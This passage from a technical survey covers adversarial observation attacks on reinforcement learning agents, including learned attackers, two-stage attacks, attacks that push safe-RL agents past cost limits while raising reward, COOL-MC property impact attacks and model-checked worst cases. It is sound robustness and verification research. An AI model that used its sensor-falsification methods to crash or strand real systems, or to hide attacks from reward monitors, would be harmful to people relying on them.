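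Memory can help with the second. With the attacker fixed, a solver for partially observable MDPs computed a good policy against it. The new policy used eight memory states and earned almost the full reward, but it only had to beat this one attacker, which did not adapt in response.

For the robots, they replaced the table with a network that learns to attack by trial and error:

1. The attacker's network sees the true state s and outputs a change to each feature.
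2. A program cuts every change back to the range from −ε to ε.
3. The victim acts on the falsified observation, and the simulator returns the next state and the victim's reward r.
4. The attacker records −r as his own reward. After a batch of such steps, PPO adjusts his network to earn more.

For this procedure, the attacker must be able to run the victim's policy in its environment many times, but does not need the policy's weights or gradients.

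The tests ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo on four robots whose observations have 11 to 111 features. The table gives the average reward of ordinary PPO policies over 50 runs.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | RS | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
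| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The negative numbers mean that the learned attacker made Ant and HalfCheetah run the wrong way, whereas RS mostly made them stop moving. Someone who had tried only RS might think that a robot standing still was the worst case.

The learned attacker did less damage to policies hardened with the 2020 training penalty, but still more than older attacks did. It reduced the hardened Walker2d policy's score from 4,487 to 2,908, while the best older attack left it at 3,668. The hardened Hopper policy averaged 1,076 under the learned attacker and 1,130 under the best older attack, but individual runs under the learned attacker varied so much that this difference means little.

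The comparison also somewhat favoured the new method. The authors trained between 100 and 200 attackers for each policy, with different settings, and reported the most damaging one, but they tried only 30 settings for RS.

They put "optimal" in quotation marks when they applied it to the trained network, and their results support this caution. RS did more damage than the learned attacker on five of the study's 28 policies, which included hardened policies and policies with memory. No attack within the same bound can do more damage than an optimal attacker, so training had not reached the optimum in at least these five cases.

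### Planning the harm first

The attacker in that study had to learn at once both what the victim should do and which falsified observation would make the victim do it. Qiaoben and colleagues, who had used two small grid worlds to show the limits of simpler attacks, separated these tasks.

In the first stage, the attacker ignores the victim and trains his own policy in the same environment with the reward reversed. This harmful policy learns to drive an agent into the worst outcome it can find. In the second stage, he attacks the victim by using gradient steps in each state to find a permitted observation that brings the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of the harmful policy. Behzadan and Munir had used a network trained to lose in a similar way in 2017, against an agent that was still learning.

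According to the paper, the two-stage attack differs from earlier targeted attacks in what it assumes about the victim's future behavior. RS values each action as if the victim would behave normally afterwards, while the two-stage attack assumes the victim will follow the harmful policy from then on, which is closer to the truth if the attack works well.

The two-stage attack can also fail, because the first stage ignores both the victim and the attack bound. Suppose the fastest way to strand the taxi is to drive north, away from the station, but no permitted falsification makes the victim do that. The first stage still produces a harmful policy that drives north, so the second stage searches for a falsification that does not exist. The attacker may then miss a false fuel reading that would have sent the taxi to another passenger when it needed to refuel. The attacker's MDP avoids this mistake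 because it contains only the actions that the attacker can provoke. Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack beats a given rival attack if the falsifications can bring the victim's behavior close enough to the harmful policy, which is more likely with a large ε.

The two-stage attack did better than the learned attacker on three of the four MuJoCo robots. It reduced the score to 112 points on Hopper, compared with 637 for the learned attacker; to −30 on Walker2d, compared with 880; and to −841 on Ant, compared with −493. On HalfCheetah the learned attacker did better, reducing the score to −658, compared with −315 for the two-stage attack. So the learned attacker fell well short of the worst case on three robots, and the two-stage attack did so on HalfCheetah. Qiaoben and colleagues allowed ε = 0.15 on Walker2d, three times the earlier bound, so their figures for that robot cannot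 be compared with those in the table above.

The separation helps most in video games. A network that attacks the observations in a game has to choose a change for each of more than 6,000 inputs, while a harmful policy only has to choose among the game's few actions. Qiaoben and colleagues considered the first approach too inefficient to include in their Atari tests. They trained their harmful policy for one million steps, whereas the victims had needed 10 or 40 million.

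With ten gradient steps per screen, the attack cut a DQN policy's average score from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders, from 9,402 to 14 in Qbert, and from 2,252 to 7 in Beam Rider. The best rival attacks left scores of 80, 158 and 134, respectively. Each average covers only five games, but the gaps are wide. In Pong, an older attack had already reached the worst possible score, so the comparison there is not very informative.

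A good plan helped less when the second stage was weak. With a single FGSM step per screen, the two-stage attack reduced the agent's score in Beam Rider to 308, while an FGSM step guided by the value function reduced it to 134.

### Agents with a safety limit

All these attackers tried to minimise reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studied safe reinforcement learning, where this is the wrong goal for an attacker. In this setting, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward. A self-driving car might earn reward for speed and incur a cost for collisions. The aim of training is to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit.

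An attack that only reduces reward can leave such an agent safe. For example, a car that stands still earns no reward but doesn't hit anything. In the experiments, MAD reduced the reward quite well but raised the cost only slightly, and in one task it raised the cost less than random noise did.

Liu and colleagues therefore proposed two other goals. The maximum-cost attack is meant to maximise the expected total cost. The maximum-reward attack is meant to raise the reward, which seems to help the victim.

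An attack that raises the victim's reward is dangerous because it can make the victim break its cost limit. Suppose the victim is the best policy that respects the limit. Victim and attacker together act as a single policy, as in the 2020 theory, and this combined policy now earns more than the best safe one. It must therefore break the limit, since otherwise it would itself be a better safe policy. Policies that earn more than the best safe one are called "tempting". They exist wherever the limit lowers the reward the agent can earn, for instance where driving too fast gets it to the goal sooner.

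Such an attack is also hard to notice. An operator who monitors performance expects an attack or a fault to lower the reward, but here the vehicles arrive early, so the attack can't be detected from the reward unless violations are also recorded.

The proof requires the victim to be exactly optimal, though a trained network is only approximately optimal. It also requires the attack bound to allow at least one attack that raises the reward. If either condition fails, the attacker may fail to gain reward, or gain it harmlessly by correcting the policy's mistakes.

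As in the 2020 theory, a deterministic optimal attacker exists for both goals. In practice, Liu and colleagues approximated this attacker with an approach like that of RS. They trained one network to estimate the future reward of the unattacked policy and another to estimate its future cost. They then used gradients to find an observation that makes the policy choose an action with a high estimated reward or cost.

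They tested the attacks on a simulated car, a drone and the four-legged Ant. In the Run task, the agent earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle but must stay in a region smaller than the circle. The bound ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others. The table shows the average reward and cost per run for policies without special protection.

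| Task | No attack: reward / cost | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

In four of the six tasks, the maximum-reward attack raised the reward and multiplied the cost. In the other two, it was easy to notice because the reward fell. The car lost a third of its reward in the Circle task, and the drone lost more than four fifths. For the drone, both new attacks also caused less cost than a version of MAD that attacks only when the estimated future cost is high, which caused a cost of 29.

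The maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attack in three tasks. No attack can cause more cost than the true maximum, so the gradient search used by the maximum-cost attack had fallen far short of it. For the car in the Circle task, the search reached a cost of 39, when the true maximum was at least 89.

Cost is a better measure of safety than reward, but it is not the probability of an accident. An average cost of 20 may mean that every run breaks the limit slightly or that a few runs break it badly. In Car-Run, the cost under attack varied by less than 1 around its average of 184, so almost every run must have broken the limit. For the drone in the Circle task, the variation was larger than the average, and the number of unsafe runs cannot be determined from these figures.

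### When no attack turns up

Apart from sampling error, a successful attack proves that the policy's worst case is at least as bad as the result of that attack. A failed attack is mainly evidence about the search, which may have missed a stronger attack.

One of the Hopper policies that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021 shows how misleading a failed attack can be. The policy's training had included an older attack guided by the value function, and that attack lowered its score only from 2,755 to 2,681. RS lowered the score to 1,219, and the learned attacker lowered it to 291. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a drone trained with random noise. In the Run task, the maximum-cost attack raised the drone's average cost to only 0.04, which looks like near-perfect safety, but the maximum-reward attack, with the same bound, raised it to 33.

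Trying more attacks narrows the gap but does not close it. A learned attacker starts with random falsifications and reinforces those that happen to do harm, so it is most likely to miss the accidents that are hardest to cause by chance. If a collision requires twenty particular falsifications in a row, and the first nineteen do no harm, the attacker may train for a long time without causing one.

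In 2020, Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to prove, for single observations, that no permitted falsification changes the action. With a Pong policy trained for this purpose, the proof succeeded for every screen in the test runs, at a bound of 1/255 per pixel, so an attacker within that bound cannot alter those runs. For Road Runner, another Atari game, it succeeded for only 47.5% of the actions. Where an action can change, the method does not show what the consequences would be. They thought it impossible to guarantee a reward under attack for most tasks because the dynamics are too complex.

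Later researchers obtained such guarantees for environments small enough to write down as a finite MDP, where a model checker can solve the attacker's problem without learning. In larger environments, attackers still have to learn an attack, as in the *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* of 2026, and failing to find one still doesn't prove that none exists.

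## 2022: measuring an attack by the exact change in a property

Finding the strongest attacker is hard, but a model checker can more easily compute how much a given attack changes the probability of an event. Gross and colleagues based their 2022 property impact attack on this calculation, which needs no trained estimate of future reward. The event can be anything that a temporal formula describes.

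To run it on a neural network, they extended COOL-MC, which three of the four authors had published earlier that year.

### Building the chain one query at a time

COOL-MC takes a trained policy and an MDP written in the PRISM language. The policy may have been trained in the PRISM model or in a separate simulator that uses OpenAI Gym, a common interface for training environments. Gross and his co-authors note that the tool assumes no formal relation between the simulator and the model, so the computed probabilities may not hold in the simulator.

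The tool builds the induced chain without listing the whole MDP, by keeping a queue of states that it still has to process:

```
queue = [s0]
while queue is not empty:
    s = next state in queue
    a = policy(s)
    for every s' with Tr(s, a, s') > 0:
        add the transition s -> s' with its probability
        if s' is new: put s' in the queue
```

When the queue is empty, Storm receives the finished chain and solves one equation per state. The network is used only as a function that returns an action, so its architecture makes no difference. An earlier method by Bacci and Parker encodes the network itself in linear constraints. It can handle continuous environments, but only certain kinds of network.

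To test how far the tool scales, Gross and his co-authors used a grid on which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. When the agent tries to move, it stays in its cell with probability 0.1. The 10-by-10 version has 1,077,628 states, and on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP. Storm could analyse the chain of a trained policy, though building the chain took almost an hour.

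| Grid | States: MDP / chain | Transitions in millions: MDP / chain | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 / 1,000,000 | 118.6 / 29.3 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 / 1,771,561 | 212.0 / 52.4 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 / 2,985,984 | 359.8 / 89.2 | 6,619 s | failed |

The chains have exactly 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶ states. The agent and the obstacles have six coordinates in total, so the policy evidently reaches every possible placement, and fixing the policy removes hardly any states. It does cut the transitions to about a quarter of the MDP's, because the chain keeps only one of the four actions in each state.

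The online documentation of COOL-MC gives a much smaller chain for the same 10-by-10 grid, with 100,000 states. The tool built it in 96 seconds, and Storm checked it in under three. However, the policy used for this chain had trained for only two episodes. The chain covers a tenth of all placements, as one would expect if the agent only moved back and forth along one line. The agent collides after 291 steps on average, while the policy in the table lasts 471. The size of a chain thus depends on how much of the environment the policy visits, and a better policy may well visit more.

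The equations give a value for every state, so they also show where a policy goes wrong. On a 4-by-4 frozen lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, an agent following one policy falls into the water with probability 0.18. All the falls happen in one place, where the policy chooses "left" next to a hole.

### One changed line

An attack changes the fourth line of the program:

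```
    a = policy(delta(s))
```

The loop below it still uses s, so the successors come from the true state. The rest of the program, including Storm's part, stays the same.

COOL-MC already had a step that changes what the policy observes, for a harmless purpose. For example, a user can make the policy observe every fuel level from 6 to 10 as 6, to see how it would drive if its tank appeared smaller. The environment still keeps track of the real fuel. Gross and colleagues used the same step to insert an attacker's false observations.

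The program has to rebuild the chain from s₀ for each attack, because a single changed action can lead to states that the policy never enters when it is not attacked. If the taxi's policy always refuels in time, its chain without an attack contains no state with an empty tank, and an analyst cannot tell from that chain what the taxi would do with one unit of fuel left.

FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, may also produce impossible observations. For example, it may add a unit to a full tank, so that the policy observes eleven units when the maximum is ten. Gross and colleagues define an attack as a map from states to states, which rules out such observations, but their FGSM formula has no step that enforces this. A false observation may also lead the policy to choose an action that is unavailable in the true state. If a model allows "drop" only with a passenger on board, an empty taxi that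 falsely observes a passenger may try it. The tool then applies its alphabetical rule instead, so part of the measured effect may come from that rule.

### Choosing one feature by its effect on the reward

FGSM changes every feature whose slope is not zero. A real attacker may control only one sensor, and the slopes do not show him which one matters most over a whole run. Chan, Wang and Yeung (2020), in *Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map*, measured this by experiment. In the simplest version of their method, the attacker proceeds as follows:

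1. He picks one feature and runs the policy N times, using FGSM to falsify only that feature in every state.
2. He records how much reward the policy loses on average.
3. He repeats this for every feature. The results form the static reward impact map, with one number per feature.
4. He attacks the deployed policy through the feature with the largest number.

The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the method from earlier work because the attacker does not change features that have little influence on the reward. The idea did not become standard, and *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still criticises gradient attacks for changing observations in all states without identifying the features that matter most.

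The map includes consequences that a gradient misses, because each run continues to its end. It also requires no transition probabilities, only an environment in which the attacker can run the policy repeatedly. However, its estimates have sampling error. For an event with a probability near one half, the frequency in 300 runs typically differs from the true value by about three percentage points. If many features have similar effects, one may have the largest average only by chance.

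### Property impact

Gross and colleagues kept this procedure but replaced the average loss of reward with an exact change in probability. For a policy π, a property P(φ), a feature fᵢ and a bound ε, their Algorithm 1 has three steps:

1. Build the induced chain without attack and compute the probability r of φ.
2. Build the chain again, with FGSM falsifying only fᵢ in every state, and compute the probability r_adv.
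3. Return |r − r_adv|.

The result is the property impact of the feature. The property impact attack computes this value for every feature, picks the feature with the largest value and falsifies it in the deployed system. The taxi has ten features, so this takes eleven chains, one without an attack and one for each feature.

The two invented taxi examples from earlier sections fit together to show the calculation. The policy computes the score u = 0.8·f − 0.4·d − 1.2 from the fuel f and the distance d to the passenger, and heads for the passenger only if u is positive. Suppose the taxi has three units of fuel and the passenger is four cells away. It then heads for the station, and the probability of running dry is 0.2. If it headed for the passenger, the probability would be 0.6. With ε = 1:

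- **Fuel alone:** the false reading is four units, u rises from −0.4 to 0.4, and the taxi heads for the passenger. The property impact is |0.2 − 0.6| = 0.4.
- **Distance alone:** the false reading is three cells, and u rises only to 0. The taxi still heads for the station, so the property impact is 0.

The attacker therefore falsifies the fuel gauge. Now suppose the passenger is one cell further away and the two probabilities stay the same. The score is −0.8. A false fuel reading raises it to 0 and a false distance raises it to −0.4. Neither changes the action, so both features have a property impact of zero. But falsifying both at once raises the score to 0.4 and sends the taxi toward the passenger. Measuring features one at a time misses any harm that requires a combination of them.

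A larger bound does not guarantee a larger property impact either. FGSM changes a single integer feature by exactly ε. With ε = 2, the policy observes a fuel level that is two units too high or too low, but never one that is off by one, although the bound permits it. The smaller error may change the policy's action even when the larger one does not. A property impact of zero therefore means only that this falsification had no effect, and Gross and colleagues call it a weak statement about robustness.

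The absolute value does not show whether the probability rose or fell. Suppose a collision has probability 0.5 without attack. Falsifying one feature lowers it to 0.1, and falsifying another raises it to 0.8. The property impacts are 0.4 and 0.3, so an attacker who wants a collision and follows the rule would pick the first feature, which makes a collision less likely. The signed difference r_adv − r would avoid this without extra computation, because the algorithm has already computed both numbers. The problem cannot arise in the taxi experiments, because every property has probability 0 without attack, so an attack cannot lower it.

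The attacker must know the MDP and the weights, and must be able to change the chosen feature in every state the agent visits. He does not need the weights during the real run, because the finished chain contains every state that the attacked policy can reach in the model, and he can store the falsification for each one in a table. This works only while the real system stays within the states of the model.

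### Freeway: one probability, estimated and computed

Gross and colleagues compared property impact with the map of Chan and colleagues in Freeway, an Atari game both groups used. The player moves a chicken across a busy road and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the other side. The run ends when the chicken arrives or a car hits it. Gross and colleagues simplified the game to get a finite model of manageable size. They placed the chicken in the middle column and used fewer pixels than the original.

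With ε = 1, they ran the policy 300 times for each pixel to estimate the loss of reward. For the property impact, they computed P(F crossed) once per pixel. Without an attack, this probability is 1, so the property impact of a pixel is the probability that falsifying it keeps the chicken from crossing.

In both maps, the pixels with the most impact lie on the chicken's path, which also agrees with the original study. Gross and colleagues compare the maps only visually and report no correlation or average difference between them. They also rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, which would hide any constant factor between them.

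The two methods should agree here. A run earns 1 if the chicken crosses and 0 otherwise, so without discounting the average reward is the probability of crossing. One method estimates this probability and the other computes it, so the comparison mainly checks that the program works. It does not test whether property impact is useful where a reward would be the wrong measure.

The 2023 conference version of the paper, by Gross and colleagues, gives a sample size of 300 for both maps in the experiment, while the longer version from December 2022 gives it only for the reward map. The longer version's description matches the algorithm, which draws no samples.

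The bound of 1 may also mean something different here than in the attacks on real screens. COOL-MC rebuilt another game, Crazy Climber, in PRISM, where a pixel is 0 if it is empty, 1 for the player, 3 for a falling object and 4 for a collision. Adding 1 to an empty pixel shows the policy a second player. If the Freeway model codes its pixels in a similar way, an attack with ε = 1 is easy to see.

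### Taxis that never arrive

For the taxi experiments, Gross and colleagues wrote six formulas about events that the victim's reward does not single out. In the list below, "station" is the cell x = 1, y = 2, "pass" means that a passenger is on board, and "jobs" is the number of completed jobs.

- **Trapped with a passenger:** fuel ≥ 4 U G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass). The tank holds at least four units until some moment from which the taxi, with one job done, keeps its passenger on board forever and never runs dry.
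- **Trapped without a passenger:** the same formula with ¬pass.
- **Dry after refuelling:** ((jobs = 0 U station) U (jobs = 0 ∧ ¬station)) U (empty ∧ jobs = 0). The authors use this for a taxi that drives to the station and runs dry afterwards, before it has finished a job.
- **Dry before the first job, with a restriction on the route:** F(empty ∧ jobs = 0) ∧ G ¬(x ≠ 1 ∧ y ≠ 2).
- **Dry with a passenger:** F(empty ∧ pass).
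- **Dry without a passenger:** F(empty ∧ ¬pass).

With ε = 1, an attack on a status flag called "done" raised the probability of the taxi becoming trapped with a passenger from 0 to 0.19. Gross and colleagues describe the trapped taxi as driving around without delivering its passenger or running out of fuel. If driving uses fuel, the taxi must keep returning to the station, so the attack has to prevent the delivery but still allow refuelling. An attack that confused the policy in every state would probably make the taxi run out of fuel.

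The next passenger's location is random, so the 0.19 probably means that the attack traps the taxi with some passengers, while others get home. But the formula doesn't require the taxi to move, so if standing still uses no fuel, a taxi that stops forever with its passenger on board also satisfies it.

Gross and colleagues also report that an attack can make the taxi visit the station first and run dry afterwards. They plotted the property impact of each feature for ε = 1 and ε = 2 and found that it depends on both the feature and the bound. But the formula they printed does not require a visit to the station. An until formula holds at once if its right-hand side is already true. Whenever the taxi is outside the station and has not finished a job, jobs = 0 ∧ ¬station is true, and the inner part of the formula is satisfied without any visit. The number of completed jobs never falls, so the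 whole formula holds for any taxi that runs dry before its first job is done. A formula that does require the order is

F(station ∧ F(empty ∧ jobs = 0))

The formula that restricts the route also has a problem. Its second half, G ¬(x ≠ 1 ∧ y ≠ 2), means that the taxi always stays in the station's column or row. The authors probably wanted G ¬(x = 1 ∧ y = 2), which means that the taxi never visits the station. The paper reports a probability of 1 for both this formula and the earlier one under the same attack, a falsified x coordinate with ε = 1. The same attack on the same policy produces the same chain, and no run can both visit the station and never visit it, so if those were the intended meanings, Storm cannot have evaluated both. The experiment does show that the attack strands the taxi before its first delivery, but the probability doesn't show where the taxi went before that.

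### Beyond standard PCTL

Gross and colleagues describe their formulas as PCTL, but four of the ten in their study are not allowed in standard PCTL, where the two sides of an until must be conditions on single states. A statement about the rest of a run, such as G(…), can appear there only inside a probability operator, which turns it into a condition on a state. For example, P≥1(G pass) holds in a state if, from that state on, the passenger stays on board forever with probability 1.

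The paper's grammar instead lets U join two path formulas, which are statements about whole runs. The two trap formulas and the refuelling formula use U this way. The formula that restricts the route joins F and G with ∧, which even this grammar does not allow. Taken literally, the grammar is also too narrow, because no rule allows a plain condition such as fuel ≥ 4 on either side of U. The other six formulas, including P(F crossed) and the two about running out of fuel with or without a passenger, are ordinary PCTL.

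The difference can change the result. Suppose a taxi has one finished job, a passenger on board and at least four units in its tank until the level drops to three. From then on, it either keeps the passenger forever or delivers him, each with probability 0.5. The nested formula has probability 0.5, because half of the runs satisfy it. To stay within standard PCTL, one could put the second part inside a probability operator:

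P(fuel ≥ 4 U P≥1(G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass)))

This gives 0 because the trap is not yet certain while the tank still holds four units, or when it first drops to three. By the time the trap is certain, the taxi has already violated fuel ≥ 4.

The four formulas are closer to linear temporal logic (LTL), which permits such nesting, so the label "PCTL" is inaccurate. The attack is still feasible with nested formulas because model checkers can compute their probabilities with a different method. The model checker translates the formula into an automaton, which reads the run step by step and tracks which parts of the formula the run has fulfilled. It then pairs each state of the chain with each state of the automaton and solves a reachability problem in the enlarged chain.

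### Can a reward express the same goals?

Rewards can express the simplest properties, so the claim by Gross and colleagues that property impact attacks can pursue goals no reward can express is too strong for those properties. Gross and Spieker (2026) note in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* that the highest probability of reaching a goal equals the highest average total reward when the agent earns 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise, the run ends there, and rewards are not discounted. Every run then earns either 1 or 0, so the average is the share of runs that reach the goal. An attacker who wants the taxi to run out of fuel with a passenger on board can use this reward.

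The attacker can define the property himself, regardless of the reward the victim learned from. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) treats attackers with their own reward as a standard category and gives crashing a vehicle as an example. Lin and colleagues had already used attacks to steer a victim toward a chosen state in 2017, and Tretschk and colleagues had used them to pursue a chosen reward in 2018.

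Discounted reward can rank attacks differently from probability. Suppose γ = 0.99, and one attack causes a collision with certainty after 150 steps, while another causes one with probability 0.3 after 10 steps. Their discounted rewards are about 0.22 and 0.27, so a learning algorithm with this discount factor would select the second attack, which fails 70% of the time. Discounting is common in reinforcement learning, which is a practical reason to compute the probability itself.

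The claim is more convincing for the victim's own reward. The conference version of the paper lists a penalty of 1,500 for a taxi that runs out of fuel away from the station, but the 2022 version doesn't list this penalty. The penalty gives an attacker who minimises the taxi's reward a strong reason to strand it. However, it is the same whether or not a passenger is on board, so it gives the attacker little reason to prefer either case, whereas temporal formulas distinguish the two.

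A goal that depends on the order of events requires extra memory in the state as well as a new reward. Suppose two taxis have run out of fuel at the same spot, with the same passenger waiting, but only one has visited the station. Their features are identical, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same for both and cannot express "visit the station first, then run out of fuel". The solution is to add a feature that starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the taxi reaches the station, and to give the attacker a reward of 1 if the taxi runs out of fuel while the feature is 1. A step counter handles deadlines in the same way. The automaton for an LTL formula provides this kind of memory automatically.

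The trap is harder to express. No single step can establish that the passenger stays on board forever, because the taxi might still deliver him later. If the attacker earned a reward for each step with a passenger on board, it would also be rewarded for long detours that end in a delivery. Reinforcement learning can still handle such goals. Gross and his co-authors cite Mungojerrie, a tool that uses it to find optimal policies for a broad class of temporal goals, including conditions that must hold forever.

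Some agents store the extra memory themselves, in a reward machine. This is an automaton that changes state when certain events occur and determines the reward. A labelling function detects these events and passes them to the machine as labels. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines an attacker who falsifies the labels so that the machine's state no longer matches what has happened. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the machine, because a false event that triggers no transition in its current state only adds noise and may reveal the attack.

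## Computing the worst case over every permitted falsification

FGSM tries only one falsification in each state, so a property impact of zero does not prove that a feature is safe. When the features are integers, however, the attack bound permits only finitely many falsifications, and a program can try them all. Gross and colleagues describe such a method in the same 2022 paper. It computes the largest change in a property's probability that an attacker can cause through a given feature when free to choose a different falsification in each state.

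### From false observations to open choices

As before, B(s) is the set of observations that the attacker may show the policy in state s, including s itself. If he can falsify only the fuel reading and ε = 1, a taxi with three units in its tank may observe two, three or four. The method queries the policy on every observation in B(s) and collects the actions:

Ω(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ in B(s), and π(ŝ) is available in s }

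Gross and colleagues call Ω a permissive policy. An ordinary policy returns one action for each state, while Ω returns every action that the attacker can provoke there. To build a model from it, the program that constructs the induced chain needs one more loop:

```
queue = [s0]
while queue is not empty:
    s = next state in queue
    for every permitted observation z in B(s):
        a = policy(z)
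        if a is available in s:
            for every s' with Tr(s, a, s') > 0:
                add the transition s -> s' under action a
                if s' is new: put s' in the queue
```

The result is an MDP, because several actions may be possible in a state. It contains every run that an attack within the bound can produce. The model checker then computes Pmax(φ) if the attacker wants φ to happen, or Pmin(φ) if the attacker wants to prevent it. The probability without attack lies between these two numbers, since B(s) includes the true observation.

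The term "permissive" comes from controller design. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, a 2015 paper, describes strategies that allow a controller several actions in each state. The aim is to allow as many actions as possible, provided that every controller that keeps to them satisfies a given property. Gross and colleagues instead let the attacker's capabilities determine the set of actions, and use the model checker to find the most harmful way to choose from it.

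Suppose the attacker wants the agent to reach a bad state, and let x(s) be the highest probability of this that he can achieve from state s. In every state from which he still has a chance and the agent has not yet reached a bad state,

x(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σₛ′ Tr(s, π(ŝ), s′) · x(s′) = max over a in Ω(s) of Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

where both maxima leave out unavailable actions. The two are equal because false observations that provoke the same action have the same effect. This is the attacker's MDP that Zhang and colleagues formulated in 2020, with the probability of a property in place of the discounted reward. A model checker can solve it exactly, apart from numerical error.

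The permitted observations can be set as a range of values rather than a maximum distance from the truth. In COOL-MC's documentation, one example for the taxi lets the fuel reading take any value from 4 to 10, so a taxi with four units of fuel may observe ten. The example's command computes the lowest and highest probabilities of running out of fuel when the reading varies in this range.

Gross and colleagues use the worst case to define robustness. A policy is (ε, α)-robust for a property φ if

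|P*(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ α

where P(φ) is the probability without attack and P*(φ) is Pmax(φ) or Pmin(φ), depending on what the attacker wants. The tolerance α is the largest change that the user is willing to accept. If a taxi runs out of fuel with probability 0.02 and an attacker can raise this to at most 0.05, its policy is (ε, 0.03)-robust.

The definition limits the change an attack can cause, not the danger itself. A policy that ignores its observations is (ε, 0)-robust for every ε, even if it crashes in every run. Anyone who needs an absolute limit on accidents should therefore compare Pmax with that limit.

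### Five positions in a row

In a small invented example, an agent moves along five positions, numbered 0 to 4, starting at position 2. Position 0 is the goal and position 4 is a pit, and the agent cannot leave either one. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1. The policy moves left when the observed position is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and right when it is 4.

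Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of ending in the pit from positions 1, 2 and 3. From the goal this probability is 0, and from the pit it is 1. Without an attack, the agent always tries to move left, so

x₁ = 0.1·x₂

x₂ = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₃

x₃ = 0.9·x₂ + 0.1

Inserting the first and third equations into the second gives x₂ = 0.18·x₂ + 0.01. The agent therefore ends in the pit with probability 1/82, or about 0.012.

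With ε = 1, the policy may observe 0, 1 or 2 at position 1, and 1, 2 or 3 at position 2. It moves left in all these cases. At position 3 it may observe 2, 3 or 4, and the last of these makes it move right. The attacker thus has a real choice only at position 3, and only the third equation changes:

x₃ = max(0.9·x₂ + 0.1, 0.1·x₂ + 0.9)

The second entry is never smaller than the first, because x₂ is at most 1. Using the second entry gives x₂ = 0.1·x₂ + 0.09, so x₂ = 0.1 and x₃ = 0.91. The worst-case attack shows the agent position 4 when it is at position 3, and its true position everywhere else.

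This attacker cannot make the agent move right from position 2, so the agent reaches position 3 only if it slips, which happens at some point in about 11% of runs. From there it ends in the pit with probability 0.91, which gives an overall probability of about 0.1.

With ε = 2, he can also show position 4 when the agent is at position 2. The equations are now

x₁ = 0.1·x₂

x₂ = max(0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₃, 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₃)

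x₃ = max(0.9·x₂ + 0.1, 0.1·x₂ + 0.9)

Suppose the attacker provokes "right" at positions 2 and 3. Then x₂ = 0.1·x₂ + 0.81, which gives x₂ = 0.9, x₁ = 0.09 and x₃ = 0.99. Inserting these values into the entries for "left" confirms the choice, since they give only 0.18 at position 2 and 0.91 at position 3.

With ε = 3, the attacker can show the agent position 4 when it is at position 1 as well. The agent then tries to move right everywhere, the mirror image of its behavior without an attack.

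| ε | Actions at position 1 | At position 2 | At position 3 | Pmax from position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | left | left | 1/82 ≈ 0.012 |
| 1 | left | left | left, right | 0.1 |
| 2 | left | left, right | left, right | 0.9 |
| 3 | left, right | left, right | left, right | 81/82 ≈ 0.988 |

For ε = 1, the attack raises the probability by about 0.088, so the policy is (1, 0.1)-robust. For ε = 2, the increase is about 0.888, so the policy is not (2, 0.1)-robust.

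All these attacks exploit the policy's response to observing position 4. In normal operation this response does no harm, because an agent that observes position 4 is already in the pit and cannot leave. Correcting the response would therefore not increase the reward during training. A policy that moves left on observing 4 would behave identically without an attack, but its probability of ending in the pit would stay at 1/82 for every ε.

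Raising ε can never lower Pmax, because every observation permitted before remains permitted. The property impact attack lacks this guarantee.

### Reading off the attack

The model checker's solution also contains the attack. In each state, the attacker looks up an action in Ω(s) that attains the maximum and picks an observation in B(s) that makes the policy choose it. As in the property impact attack, he can store these false observations in a table, one per state. Gross and colleagues illustrate this with a model that also has five states, in which a single reading that is one unit too high in state 1 raises the probability of reaching state 2 from 0 to 1.

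Choosing any action that attains the maximum can go wrong, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, point out. Suppose that with ε = 1 the attacker could also make the agent stand still at position 3. The equation there becomes

x₃ = max(x₃, 0.9·x₂ + 0.1, 0.1·x₂ + 0.9)

Standing still has the value x₃ = 0.91, the same as moving right, so both actions attain the maximum. But an attacker who makes the agent stand still at every step never gets it into the pit. The new equation also has more than one solution, since x₃ = 1 satisfies it, with x₂ at about 0.11. The discount factor in Zhang and colleagues' equations rules out extra solutions, but the equations for probabilities have no discount factor. The correct values are those of the least solution.

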